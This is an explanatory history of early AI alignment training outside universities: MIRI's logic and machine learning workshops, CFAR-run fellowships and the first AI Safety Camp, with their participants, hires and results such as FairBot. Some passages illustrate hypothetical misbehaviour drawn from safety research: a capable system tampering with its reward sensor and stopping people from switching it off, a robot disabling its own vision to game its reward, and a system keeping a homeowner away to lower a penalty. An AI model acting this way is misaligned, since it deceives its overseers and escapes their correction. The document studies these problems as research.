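# How early AI safety trained researchers outside universities: MIRI workshops, summer fellowships, CFAR programs and the first AI Safety Camp

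## Why people looked for training outside universities

Between 2012 and 2019, a few small nonprofits and volunteer groups trained people to do research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. They ran mathematics workshops, paid the expenses of local study groups, held a summer fellowship of two to three weeks, and in April 2018 brought five small teams to Gran Canaria to work on research projects for ten days. None of these programs gave a degree. They existed because students who wanted to work on alignment then could rarely find a department that taught it or a professor who would supervise them.

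Around 2012 the goal was usually called "Friendly AI", and people who used that name were thinking of machines much smarter than any human. MIRI (2013) defined a Friendly AI as a "stably self-improving AI with humane values", meaning a program that could repeatedly rewrite its own code without its purposes drifting. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, shows the difficulty most clearly. If the reward is the score in an Atari game, the program learns to play well. But a far more capable system with access to the world outside the game could also maximize its reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and then keeping anyone from switching the system off. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organization that later funded much of the field, pointed out in *Potential Risks from Advanced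 Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that this would be a formally correct solution to the problem the programmers had set. Tests on a weaker version of the system might never reveal it.

Most of the early training came from two connected organizations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. CFAR taught reasoning techniques in residential workshops of roughly 25 to 60 people. It grew out of Yudkowsky's frustration that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk. Anna Salamon, who had been on MIRI's staff since 2008, volunteered in 2011 to work on the problem, according to Timelines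 Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. CFAR took its name in 2012, became a separate organization, and later ran several programs with or for MIRI.

### MIRI's change of plan in 2013

From about 2006, MIRI put most of its effort into outreach, chiefly an annual conference called the Singularity Summit and Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. In mid-2012 Singularity University offered to take over the conference, and MIRI provisionally decided to do less outreach if the deal went through. The deal closed that December, according to the outreach installment of MIRI's *2013 in Review*. The organization took the name MIRI on 30 January 2013. In April, after three months of planning with input from more than 20 outside advisers, it announced that it would cut outreach further and shift its research to what it called Friendly AI math.

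MIRI left outreach because it doubted that more publicity would achieve much, and because two more prestigious university institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, had begun to do the same work. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a discussion that October in which Yudkowsky explained why MIRI was taking up technical work. He said that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem on its own and that he did not expect this to change, so MIRI would have to do the work itself. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, agreed that nobody else would make the technical progress, and added that academics responded better to technical research than to strategy. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the critics present, was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the work.

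The new plan needed researchers, and MIRI had hardly any. At the end of 2013 it had five full-time employees, and only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Money for hiring was tight, and small workshops let MIRI try out people and formats cheaply before committing to a salary. According to the research installment of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the workshops and the written descriptions of open problems were meant to find people to hire, introduce more researchers to the subject, and make progress on the problems themselves. Recruitment was therefore an aim from the start, which matters when counting how many participants later worked for MIRI. A year later, MIRI recalled that it had entered 2014 with problems identified and "very few people available to do the work", and that it had spent most of that year's research effort on attracting newcomers.

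### Two kinds of researcher

MIRI's research program, later known as agent foundations, concerns the mathematics of idealized reasoners and draws on logic, probability, decision theory and the theory of self-reference. One of its standard problems involves an agent that will replace itself with an improved successor only if it can prove the successor trustworthy. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Such an agent therefore cannot fully prove the trustworthiness of a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does.

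This report calls people who work on such questions theorists because they produce definitions, proofs and arguments, including work in formal philosophy. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", whose core result came out of MIRI's first research workshop in November 2012, gets around this obstacle by assigning probabilities to sentences. The researchers could do this work with a whiteboard and colleagues to talk to.

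A machine learning experimentalist trains or tests models that learn from data, and reports measurements. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the leading AI labs at the time, jointly published a method for teaching a system a task without writing down a reward. A person judges samples of the system's behavior, and those judgments guide its further training. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, singled out the work as a promising direction. Producing this kind of result requires working code and a record of how well the trained system performed, so a researcher needs programming skill and access to computers as well as an idea.

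The early programs have a reputation for producing theorists and philosophers. Whether that reputation is accurate depends on what participants did later and on how much the programs taught them, since some had most of their training before they arrived.

### Why a degree was a hard way in

A research field needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on its problems, and venues where the two can meet. Each waits on the others. Dewey, who managed Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, called this a puzzle of chickens and eggs, and was still describing it as unsolved in 2017. Money followed the same path. Academic grants commonly paid for part of a professor's time and much of the time of several students, so a student whose professor had no interest in alignment would usually have had no salary for working on it either. (Open Philanthropy began to fund PhD students directly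 in 2018.)

A 2016 grant suggests how few such professors there were. On 29 August 2016, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) at the University of California, Berkeley, received $5,555,550 over five years to open under Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) said Russell seemed more focused on these risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic the funder knew of. Open Philanthropy was justifying its own grant, but it had also spent months looking for people to fund. Before that grant, a student could apply to work with Russell or a few others, and most universities had no such professor.

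Academic departments also gave researchers little reason to work on AI safety. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the fields of AI and machine learning offered little incentive, "culturally and institutionally", to engage with the risks, and that the staff of safety organizations overlapped very little with experienced mainstream researchers. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015) warned that the work carried professional risk because the wider academic community had not integrated it and did not much respect it.

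Not all AI researchers were hostile, though. Karnofsky's colleagues asked 35 for a conversation and spoke with 25, about three-quarters of whom were tenure-track academics or senior people at private laboratories. They met fewer strong skeptics than they had expected, and usually found that people had not spent much time on the question. The sample leans friendly, because a few prominent researchers whom they suspected of skepticism declined to talk. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, remembers a colder reception. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, he says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

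The AI safety community also contributed to its distance from universities. In 2013, the most common complaint MIRI heard from the researchers it most wanted was that its work was too informal, or too unclear to follow without more effort than they wanted to make. A professor could turn a student away for those reasons without having any view about superintelligent machines. *The Role of Academia in AI Safety*, a later essay, argues that the early community favored independent centers such as MIRI because it thought academia was not ready to build the field.

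A determined student could have taken a degree anyway and worked on alignment under another label, as MIRI acknowledged. Muehlhauser could find earlier related work in an established discipline for every open problem that Yudkowsky had described, and many of the problems could pass as ordinary questions in logic, economics or computer science. But he thought people who approached them that way tended to drift, and could work all day close to the subject without producing anything useful to it. His impression came from one year's experience, and MIRI had an interest in the answer. Still, a willing supervisor who didn't know the field could not have given a student a sense of which version of a problem mattered.

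In *Leveraging Academia*, Andrew Critch, a mathematician and co-founder of CFAR, guessed that if a new researcher needs 100 hours of guidance, perhaps 10 have to come from someone already in the field, and researchers in neighboring disciplines can supply the other 90. He called the figure a gross oversimplification. If it is even roughly right, a short workshop could help a doctoral student a great deal, but would help someone with no research training much less. Consistent with this, 80,000 Hours called a PhD a natural next step that people could sometimes skip, and took the ability to do well in a top-20 graduate program as a sign of fitness for technical work.

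The nonprofits could not easily supply even the 10 hours. Critch used to answer nearly everyone who wrote to ask how to enter the field, often with many hours of conversation, but had to stop as the requests multiplied. In February 2018, Tom McGrath, Chris Pasek and the other organizers of the *AI Safety Research Camp* still said that the bottleneck their camp should relieve was the small number of experts available to train newcomers.

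### What a research degree supplies

A science doctorate combines at least seven things. A program offered as a substitute for all or part of a doctorate can be checked against them.

- Selection. Admissions committees sort applicants by grades, references and earlier research, before anyone invests years in them.
- Coursework, with examinations, that brings a student up to the edge of an established subject. Alignment had no agreed syllabus in 2012.
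- Several years of paid time. Its value for alignment varied by discipline: CFAR's notice of *Deliberate Grad School* (2015) pointed out that doctorates in mathematics, statistics, philosophy and theoretical computer science leave a student far freer than laboratory sciences do.
- A supervisor, and other researchers to watch at work. Critch, in *Deliberate Grad School*, recalls learning from an adviser, Bernd Sturmfels, that a paper gets written much faster when coauthors pass rough drafts quickly back and forth.
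- Equipment and computing. A logician needs almost none. An experimentalist may need a great deal, although some experiments run cheaply in a gridworld, a simulated board of squares on which a learning program moves about.
- Peer review, which in machine learning happens mainly through conferences. Reviewers catch errors, and they also tell a beginner what the field counts as a result.
- A credential that employers and funders can read without having to judge the research themselves.

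The camp's organizers said their program was not a full replacement for a PhD or master's, and they expected advisers to be less closely involved with teams than supervisors are with students. They saw one advantage over a degree, which was that people unsure whether research suited them could find out with a small commitment, while a doctoral student may need years.

### The programs, 2012–2019

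This report uses the dates for MIRI's and CFAR's events from the two chronologies on Timelines Wiki where available. Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organizers, co-wrote the account of the first camp.

- November 2012: MIRI holds its first research workshop, with four participants. Five more follow between April and December 2013.
- 2014: MIRI launches MIRIx, which pays the expenses of independently organized local groups.
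- May to August 2015: MIRI runs six short introductory workshops on its research topics.
- 7–26 July 2015: CFAR runs the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program. The program returns every summer through 2019.
- 2016–2017: MIRI holds workshops that take in machine learning.
- February 2018: CFAR and MIRI hold the first AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshop, with seven more that year and many in 2019.
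- April 2018: volunteers run the first AI Safety Camp on Gran Canaria, and plan a second for Prague in October.

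## MIRI's research workshops on logic and decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff met in Berkeley from 11 to 18 November 2012 to work on one problem. Only Yudkowsky was on MIRI's staff. Christiano was a graduate student in computer science at UC Berkeley, and Bárász and Herreshoff were engineers at Google. MIRI treated the week as an experiment, and its success led to five more workshops in 2013.

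The four wanted a way around the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates for self-modifying agents. Christiano arrived with the idea of replacing truth with probability. Tarski's theorem rules out a definition of truth within the language, but the language could perhaps contain a function P that gives the probability a reasoner assigns to each sentence, with the reasoner being right about its own probabilities in this sense:

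if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1

If the reasoner's probability for a sentence φ lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does.

A self-referential sentence shows how the rule avoids paradox. Let G be the sentence "the reasoner gives G a probability below one half". If the reasoner gave G a probability of 0.4, the rule would make it certain that its probability for G is below one half. G asserts exactly this, so the probability should have been 1. A probability of 0.6 fails too, because the reasoner would then be certain that G is false. The probability must therefore be one half. The reasoner can know its own probabilities to any degree of precision, but not exactly. It is certain that its probability for G lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower interval around one half, but it never becomes certain on which side of one half the value falls.

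The group spent most of the week proving that successive versions of the idea failed, and a day after the workshop was due to end, they found one that looked workable. Their proof for this version relies on a fixed-point theorem, which shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. MIRI acknowledged that it was still an open question whether a similar approach would get around Löb's theorem.

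### The series from 2012 to 2018

The table is based on MIRI's *Research Workshops*, which lists the events and their participants. It leaves out the machine learning workshops of 2016–2017 and four larger workshops that MIRI held in May and June 2016 as part of a colloquium series on AI robustness.

| Date | Length | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 8 days | 4 | Truth and probability |
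| April 2013 | 3 weeks | 12 | Several open problems at once |
| July 2013 | 1 week | 8 | Self-modifying agents, probabilities for mathematical statements |
| September 2013 | 1 week | 11 | Decision theory |
| November 2013 (Oxford) | 1 week | 11 | Same subjects as July |
| December 2013 | 1 week | 13 | Same subjects as July |
| May 2014 | 9 days | 9 | Decision theory, self-modifying agents |
| May–August 2015 | Six workshops of 3 days | 9 to 11 each | Introductions to MIRI's research topics |
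| April 2016 | 3 days | 8 | Self-reference in automated theorem provers |
| August 2016 | 3 days | 9 | Decision theory |
| November 2016 | 3 days | 13 | Agent foundations |
| March 2017 | 2 days | 11 | Introduction to agent foundations |
| November 2017 | 2 days | 10 | Overlap between MIRI's research and Christiano's |
| July 2018 | 3 days | 13 | Open problems, mainly for research interns |

At its April 2013 workshop, MIRI tried as many problems with as many people as it could, to learn quickly which problems were tractable and who was likely to contribute. It had planned for the eight newcomers to leave after nine days while the original four continued, but five people stayed for the full three weeks. Later workshops were smaller in scope and usually lasted a week.

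Each workshop that year opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems it would address. Seven visitors came for the first day only. One of them, Nik Weaver, had written a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on self-modifying agents, and gave a tutorial on it in December. After the tutorials, the participants worked on the problems together, and anyone with a result wrote it up, often much later.

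MIRI judged that the July workshop made less progress per day than April's. Its main result was a negative one about how a reasoner might learn mathematics from examples. A reasoner could check more and more cases of a statement such as "every even number above two is the sum of two primes" and grow more confident in it, as a scientist does with a law of nature. The participants proved that a method which eventually becomes certain of every true statement of this form can end up giving probability zero to true statements of a more complicated form, such as "for every number there is a larger one with a certain property".

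Participants returned to the subject at the December workshop. Benja Fallenstein, a graduate student at Bristol, described one difficulty in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*. If a reasoner learns that exactly 90% of the numbers up to some very large limit have a property, it should assign a probability of 0.9 that an arbitrary number in that range has the property. The best method proposed until then gave about 0.5.

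Fallenstein explained that results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear even as drafts. In December the participants therefore set aside time during the workshop week and the days after it to write quickly. They produced seven unusually short reports, which made up most of MIRI's ten technical reports for 2013. Fallenstein wrote three of them, and Nate Soares, who was attending his first workshop, wrote another.

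Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, thought the organization had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all earlier years combined. He added that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress before 2013, most of it unpublished, than the workshops made that year.

### Who came in 2013

Thirty-five researchers attended at least one of the five workshops in 2013. Three of the 35 were women. Fifteen had a PhD: nine in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science, and one jointly in philosophy and computer science. Three were faculty members at the level of assistant professor or above. MIRI described the participants as mostly graduate students, postdocs and independent researchers.

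Most of them therefore already had a place at a university. MIRI's rosters first list 26 of the 35 with a university or research institute, and five with Google. A week-long workshop in Berkeley did not have to teach logic from the beginning, and it introduced doctoral students in logic to problems and colleagues that their own departments lacked.

MIRI opened an application form in June 2013 and received 227 serious applications by the end of the year. By the time of its review, it had processed 180 of them and judged 60 promising. Twenty-three of those 60 attended a workshop in 2013, and MIRI had had little or no previous contact with about half of the 23. One newcomer, Soares, was a Google engineer who had taught himself much of the mathematics. MIRI invited him on trial for the first two days of the December workshop, with the option to stay if things went well, which they did.

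First-time participants gave a median rating of 8.5, on a scale from 0 to 10, for how happy they were to have come. MIRI published no measure of what people had learned.

Muehlhauser had two main criticisms of his own program. The first was that the participants, though very bright, were almost all under 30 and had few publications. More experienced researchers would probably have known more of the related literature, chosen better research tactics, and written better for peer review. The second was that the workshops had introduced many people to the problems, but fewer than he had hoped went on to work on them independently. He thought this was partly because people drift when they treat the problems as ordinary mathematics, and partly because MIRI's writing was unclear.

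Twenty-one of the 35 came to only one workshop, and most of them then went back to the demands of a degree or job, which may be another, simpler reason. Not everyone left convinced, either. Jacob Steinhardt, who had attended the April workshop, questioned in October 2013 whether mathematicians had the best skills for the problem.

### How two programs prove that they will cooperate

One of the April results concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. But each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so game theorists usually expect both to defect when they play only once. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied what happens when the players are computer programs that can read each other's source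 code.

Game theorists had known since the 1980s that a program can get cooperation by comparing its opponent's code with its own, cooperating if the two are identical and defecting otherwise. Nobody can exploit such a program, but an irrelevant change to one copy, such as an added comment, makes the two defect against each other, as Andrew Critch noted in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Simulating the opponent does not work, because the opponent may be simulating the program in turn, and then the two simulations never end.

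The workshop's participants studied a program they called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof has to start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

What FairBot does against another FairBot is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. At first sight, it is consistent for both to find a proof and cooperate, or for both to fail and defect.

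Löb's theorem says that if the axioms prove "□X implies X", where □X means "there is a proof of X", then they prove X itself. This creates an obstacle for self-modifying agents, because an agent that could prove "□X implies X" for every statement X could prove every statement, including the false ones.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and let B be the statement that the second FairBot cooperates with the first. The proof has five steps.

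1. □A implies B, and □B implies A. This follows from reading the code, since each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other one does.
2. So if □A and □B both hold, then A and B both hold.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can get a proof of A and a proof of B from it. So □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, □(A and B) implies "A and B".
5. Step 4 has exactly the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in place of X. The axioms therefore prove "A and B".

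Each FairBot searches for a proof that the other cooperates. Step 5 guarantees that one exists, so both find it and cooperate. Mutual defection does not occur because FairBot acts on a proof of cooperation and never searches for a proof of defection. The two programs don't need to have the same code. The argument requires only step 1, so two FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate.

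FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect and score more. Christiano's answer was PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against the program that always cooperates, and is as hard to exploit as FairBot.

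To check how an opponent treats a program that always defects, PrudentBot uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without this axiom, it could not prove that FairBot defects against such a program. That proof requires ruling out a proof of the false statement "this program cooperates", which means assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

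Barasz and colleagues asked whether their result meant that intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". In their model, players exchange source code with perfect reliability, and the searches for proofs might take far too long to run. No program can do best against every possible opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes that particular program. Patrick LaVictoire, one of the paper's six authors, saw the model as a toy universe for studying decision theory.

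Critch proved a version of the result for programs with limited computing resources, published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a machine learning paper, still uses Löb's theorem to derive FairBot's cooperation with itself.

### What the work exercised

MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014) reconstructs who contributed what from interviews with many of the people involved. In December 2011, well before the workshop, Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich, posted a formal model of a decision theory that people had been discussing on a mailing list. The list had grown out of a meeting MIRI held in 2010. Slepnev was also the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate.

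LaVictoire, then a mathematics postdoc, read this work and tried to formalize a related theory. He had a candidate by April 2012, but that August Slepnev showed him that it was fatally flawed. LaVictoire repaired it in September and started a draft paper, but by October he had found that the repaired program failed his own test of optimality.

The draft was in roughly that state when the April 2013 workshop began. LaVictoire gave a tutorial on it, and the others adjusted his program until they arrived at a simpler and more general class of programs that includes FairBot. Bárász and Herreshoff wrote software to work out how any two programs in the class would play against each other. Christiano found PrudentBot near the end of the workshop.

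Checking and repairing the paper took another nine months. In September, Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher at the University of Southern California, found that one of the proofs was harder than LaVictoire had thought. Herreshoff's attempt to fix it grew so long that LaVictoire removed the proof. In December, Fallenstein found a gap in another argument and fixed it. LaVictoire put the finished paper online in January 2014, about two years after Slepnev's post, and a version appeared at a workshop of AAAI-14, a major AI conference.

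The workshop was three intense weeks in the middle of a long project. Participants practiced turning a vague idea about trust between rational agents into a definition, looking for a case that breaks the definition, and finding a simpler one. They got expert criticism within minutes rather than months. Someone who already knew how to write a proof could learn a lot about choosing problems, but anyone who didn't would have struggled to follow the tutorial.

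The work involved hardly any experimental skill, even though several participants were professional programmers. Bárász and Herreshoff's software calculates the one correct answer for each pair of programs. A machine learning experimenter has to collect or choose data, get a model to train, decide what to compare it with, and work out whether a difference in the results is real or due to chance. None of this comes up when the answer is a theorem, so a participant could have attended every workshop in the 2013 logic series without practicing any of these skills.

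### Veterans and newcomers, 2014–2018

MIRI held five workshops in 2013 but only one in 2014. It wanted to give its researchers time to write up existing results, and to spend more effort on recruiting. The nine people who met that May to work on decision theory and self-modifying agents had all attended earlier workshops.

In 2015 MIRI turned to newcomers, running six three-day introductory workshops between May and August. Many of the invitations went to its applicants and to members of MIRIx, its network of local study groups. Three workshops covered decision theory, two covered logical uncertainty (the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved), and one covered how an agent can reason reliably about successors smarter than itself.

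The same four MIRI researchers (Yudkowsky, Fallenstein, Soares and LaVictoire) attended all six workshops, each of which lasted a long weekend and had five to seven guests. The rosters list 40 different guests, 35 of whom had not attended any of the 2012–2014 workshops. They included graduate students, a few academics and several software engineers.

At the first workshop of the summer, which lasted three days, Scott Garrabrant, a mathematics graduate student at UCLA, proposed a conjecture about logical counterfactuals. These are questions about what would have happened if a program had given a different output from the one its code determines, and Garrabrant thought the lengths of proofs might help answer them. The group revised the conjecture, and Sam Eisenstat, another guest at the workshop, then showed that both versions were false. MIRI explored several approaches based on proof length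 during the year and rejected them (MIRI 2016).

From 2016 the workshops were short, and most were for people who already knew the subject. The August 2016 workshop admitted only veterans, and most participants that November were veterans too. A weekend workshop in March 2017 was meant for people with technical training who had not worked much with MIRI. In July 2018 a workshop brought together research interns from MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

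### The people MIRI hired

The workshops were most useful for recruiting. In 2014 and 2015 MIRI hired six full-time researchers to join Yudkowsky, all of whom had first attended a workshop.

| Researcher | First workshop | Joined MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Benja Fallenstein | April 2013 | April 2014 |
| Nate Soares | December 2013 | April 2014 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | April 2013 | March 2015 |
| Jessica Taylor | April 2013 | August 2015 |
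| Andrew Critch | April 2013 | September 2015 |
| Scott Garrabrant | May 2015 | December 2015 |

Four of the six had been among the twelve people at the April 2013 workshop. MIRI also offered Bárász a job in 2015, and he planned to join later. Soares moved from research to running the organization, which left MIRI with six full-time researchers at the end of 2015.

It is harder to say how much the workshops trained these people. MIRI (2015) credited its fundraiser and summer workshops when it announced that it was hiring Garrabrant and Bárász. But Garrabrant had visited MIRI to do research in 2014, and Bárász had attended the first workshop in 2012. Critch had a doctorate from Berkeley and had co-founded CFAR, and LaVictoire was a postdoc who had worked on these questions for a year before his first workshop. For people like them, a workshop was mainly a way to find out whether they and MIRI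 wanted to work together. Soares is the clearest case of a newcomer who entered research through the workshops, and he had studied hard on his own before he came.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities over time. Participants in the July and December 2013 workshops had worked on the problem of how to assign such probabilities. All five authors had attended MIRI workshops, and four were among the six hires.

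In 2016 Open Philanthropy had its technical advisers and eight outside academics review five of MIRI's best results from the previous 18 months, and it asked in particular for work by newer staff. The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. One exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had both been at the Oxford workshop. Its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Nobody outside Open Philanthropy's own advisers reviewed the logical induction result, which was still unpublished. MIRI had predicted that, however much progress it had made, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for.

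Open Philanthropy's advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would have achieved substantially more in the same time.

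## MIRI's workshops on machine learning, 2016–2017

In 2016 MIRI started a second research program, on machine learning, and held workshops for it in much the same format as its logic workshops. The logic workshops had given participants very little practice with experiments, and the new series is a rough test of whether their subject was the reason. If it was, weekends on machine learning should have led participants to train models and measure the results.

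### The 2016 colloquium

MIRI began with a longer, less structured event, a series of talks and workshops held with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at MIRI's office from 27 May to 17 June 2016. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* lists four weekly themes: making AI systems understandable to people, making them fail gracefully, specifying what people want from them, and designing agents that have to deal with other agents. Small groups worked on problems at weekends, and Mondays and Tuesdays were mostly free. Attendance cost nothing, and people could come for a single talk.

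More than 50 people from 25 institutions took part in the colloquium, and about 15 attended on an average day, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016). It attracted experienced researchers, who had mostly been absent from the logic workshops. The speakers included Stuart Russell, Bart Selman of Cornell, and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, who was then president of AAAI, the main American association for AI research.

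Much of the activity that MIRI recorded was theoretical, but Rafael Cosman and other attendees built test environments for OpenAI Gym, a public collection of tasks for reinforcement learning. Some of these environments dealt with interruptibility, the question of whether a program will let people stop it. A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) mentioned a set of safety tasks that were probably these. The tasks it mentioned all used one simple problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart.

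MIRI thought the colloquium had gone well and led to some new collaborations. Attendees said the event needed more structure, so MIRI decided to make future events shorter and more focused, like its earlier workshops. The machine learning workshops that followed lasted two or three days, which left little time for writing and testing software.

### Two lists of problems

MIRI based the workshops on two documents from the middle of 2016. The first came mostly from industry. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five ways in which a machine learning system could cause accidents. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain and one at OpenAI. The other two, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had attended MIRI's April 2013 workshop. They illustrated each problem with an office cleaning robot:

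- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away candy wrappers but keep stray phones, and it can't ask about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
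- Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean in an office, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today", and they proposed experiments for each one.

The second document, MIRI's own *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), listed eight problems, several of which overlap with the five above. MIRI promised to spend about half of its research time on the new agenda, which was partly meant for a pessimistic scenario in which powerful AI arrives soon and resembles the deep learning systems of the day.

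Jessica Taylor, who led the program, and her colleagues required solutions to work for systems far more capable than any that existed. They considered a method unsatisfactory if it worked in 2016 but would predictably fail later, so a successful experiment on an existing system could settle very little. That October, Taylor told an online audience that one of her goals was to build "theoretical tools". She explained that researchers at MIRI typically asked how one would achieve some outcome given a capability that nobody had yet, such as unlimited computing power.

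The agenda did allow for experiments. One suggestion was to build Atari-style games with deliberate glitches, and to look for methods that make a program score well without exploiting the glitches.

### Side effects, odd screwdrivers and trying too hard

Both documents discuss how to penalize side effects. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but cannot list everything else the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a penalty for change in general:

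score = task reward − λ × d(current state, starting state)

Here d measures how much two states of the room differ, and λ sets how heavily the difference counts. But the robot would also try to stop other people from changing the room. A better method compares the current state with the state the room would be in if the robot had stood still, so that the robot is penalized only for changes it caused. But standing still can do harm, such as when the robot is carrying something heavy. The result also depends on how d describes the room. A spinning fan, for example, might count as constantly changing or as not changing at all.

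Taylor and colleagues pointed out that such a penalty also counts effects that people want. If a system builds a house, the penalty includes the changes in the owner's life after moving in, so the system could lower it by keeping the owner out. They suggested using a formal model of cause and effect to exempt whatever follows from achieving the goal, but this would also exempt unwelcome effects, such as a badly designed house falling down.

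Conservative concepts are meant to keep a system from making things that fit the rule it learned but are not what people wanted. Suppose a system has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and has to make a new screwdriver. If it learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, the rule may also admit a uselessly tiny screwdriver, which is cheap to make. If it learns the narrowest rule, only the original 10,000 screwdrivers qualify, so it cannot make a new one. The aim is a concept between these extremes that lets the system make ordinary screwdrivers.

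Asking the system for the object it most confidently classifies as a screwdriver does not help, because classifiers can be confident and wrong. In the 2016 MIRI talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor gave the well-known example of an image classifier that correctly identified a panda with 57% confidence, then labeled it a gibbon with 99% confidence after researchers changed the picture very slightly.

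The third problem, mild optimization, is how to build a system that does a job well enough and then stops. Setting a target does not guarantee this. If the system must make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% probability, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would also meet the target.

Taylor had earlier proposed a "quantilizer", which starts from a range of actions that are safe on average, ranks them by their chance of success, and picks one at random from the top 1%. Each action in that top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as it was in the original range, so the expected harm is at most 100 times the original average. A system that always takes the highest-ranked action has no such limit, because that action might be the one disastrous choice in the range. It is hard to find a range that is safe on average and whose top 1% is still good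 enough to do the job.

A researcher can study any of these problems with definitions and proofs or with experiments, such as putting a learning program in a simulated room with a vase and observing what it does.

### Four weekends in Berkeley

The table is based on the rosters and notes that MIRI published. Goodhart's law, which appears twice, is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people or programs aim at it.

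| Date | Participants | Guests' affiliations | Recorded topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26–28 August 2016 | 11 (3 from MIRI) | UC Berkeley, Montreal, Harvard, the Future of Life Institute, companies | Interpretable and causal models of the environment; penalties for side effects; measuring the quality of an explanation; a formal model of Goodhart's law that leads to mild optimization |
| 21–23 October 2016 | 8 (5 from MIRI) | Google; one guest with none listed | Learning concepts under different descriptions of the world; AI that carries out limited tasks; censored representations; conservative concepts |
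| 1–3 December 2016 | 10 (5 from MIRI) | Google and smaller companies | Recognizing categories without training examples; how quantilizing differs from other ways of restraining a system; generative adversarial networks and Goodhart's law; mathematical definitions of conservative concepts |
| 1–2 April 2017 | 17 (3 from MIRI) | Pennsylvania, Berkeley, NYU, Illinois, Rice, MIT, Uber and smaller companies; five guests with none listed | None |

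Most of the twelve recorded topics call for a definition or a formal model. A few are closer to ordinary machine learning, such as generative adversarial networks, which researchers routinely train. In these pairs of models, one produces images and the other classifies images as real or generated. But the December group discussed them together with Goodhart's law, and MIRI's notes do not mention anyone training a model at any of the four weekends.

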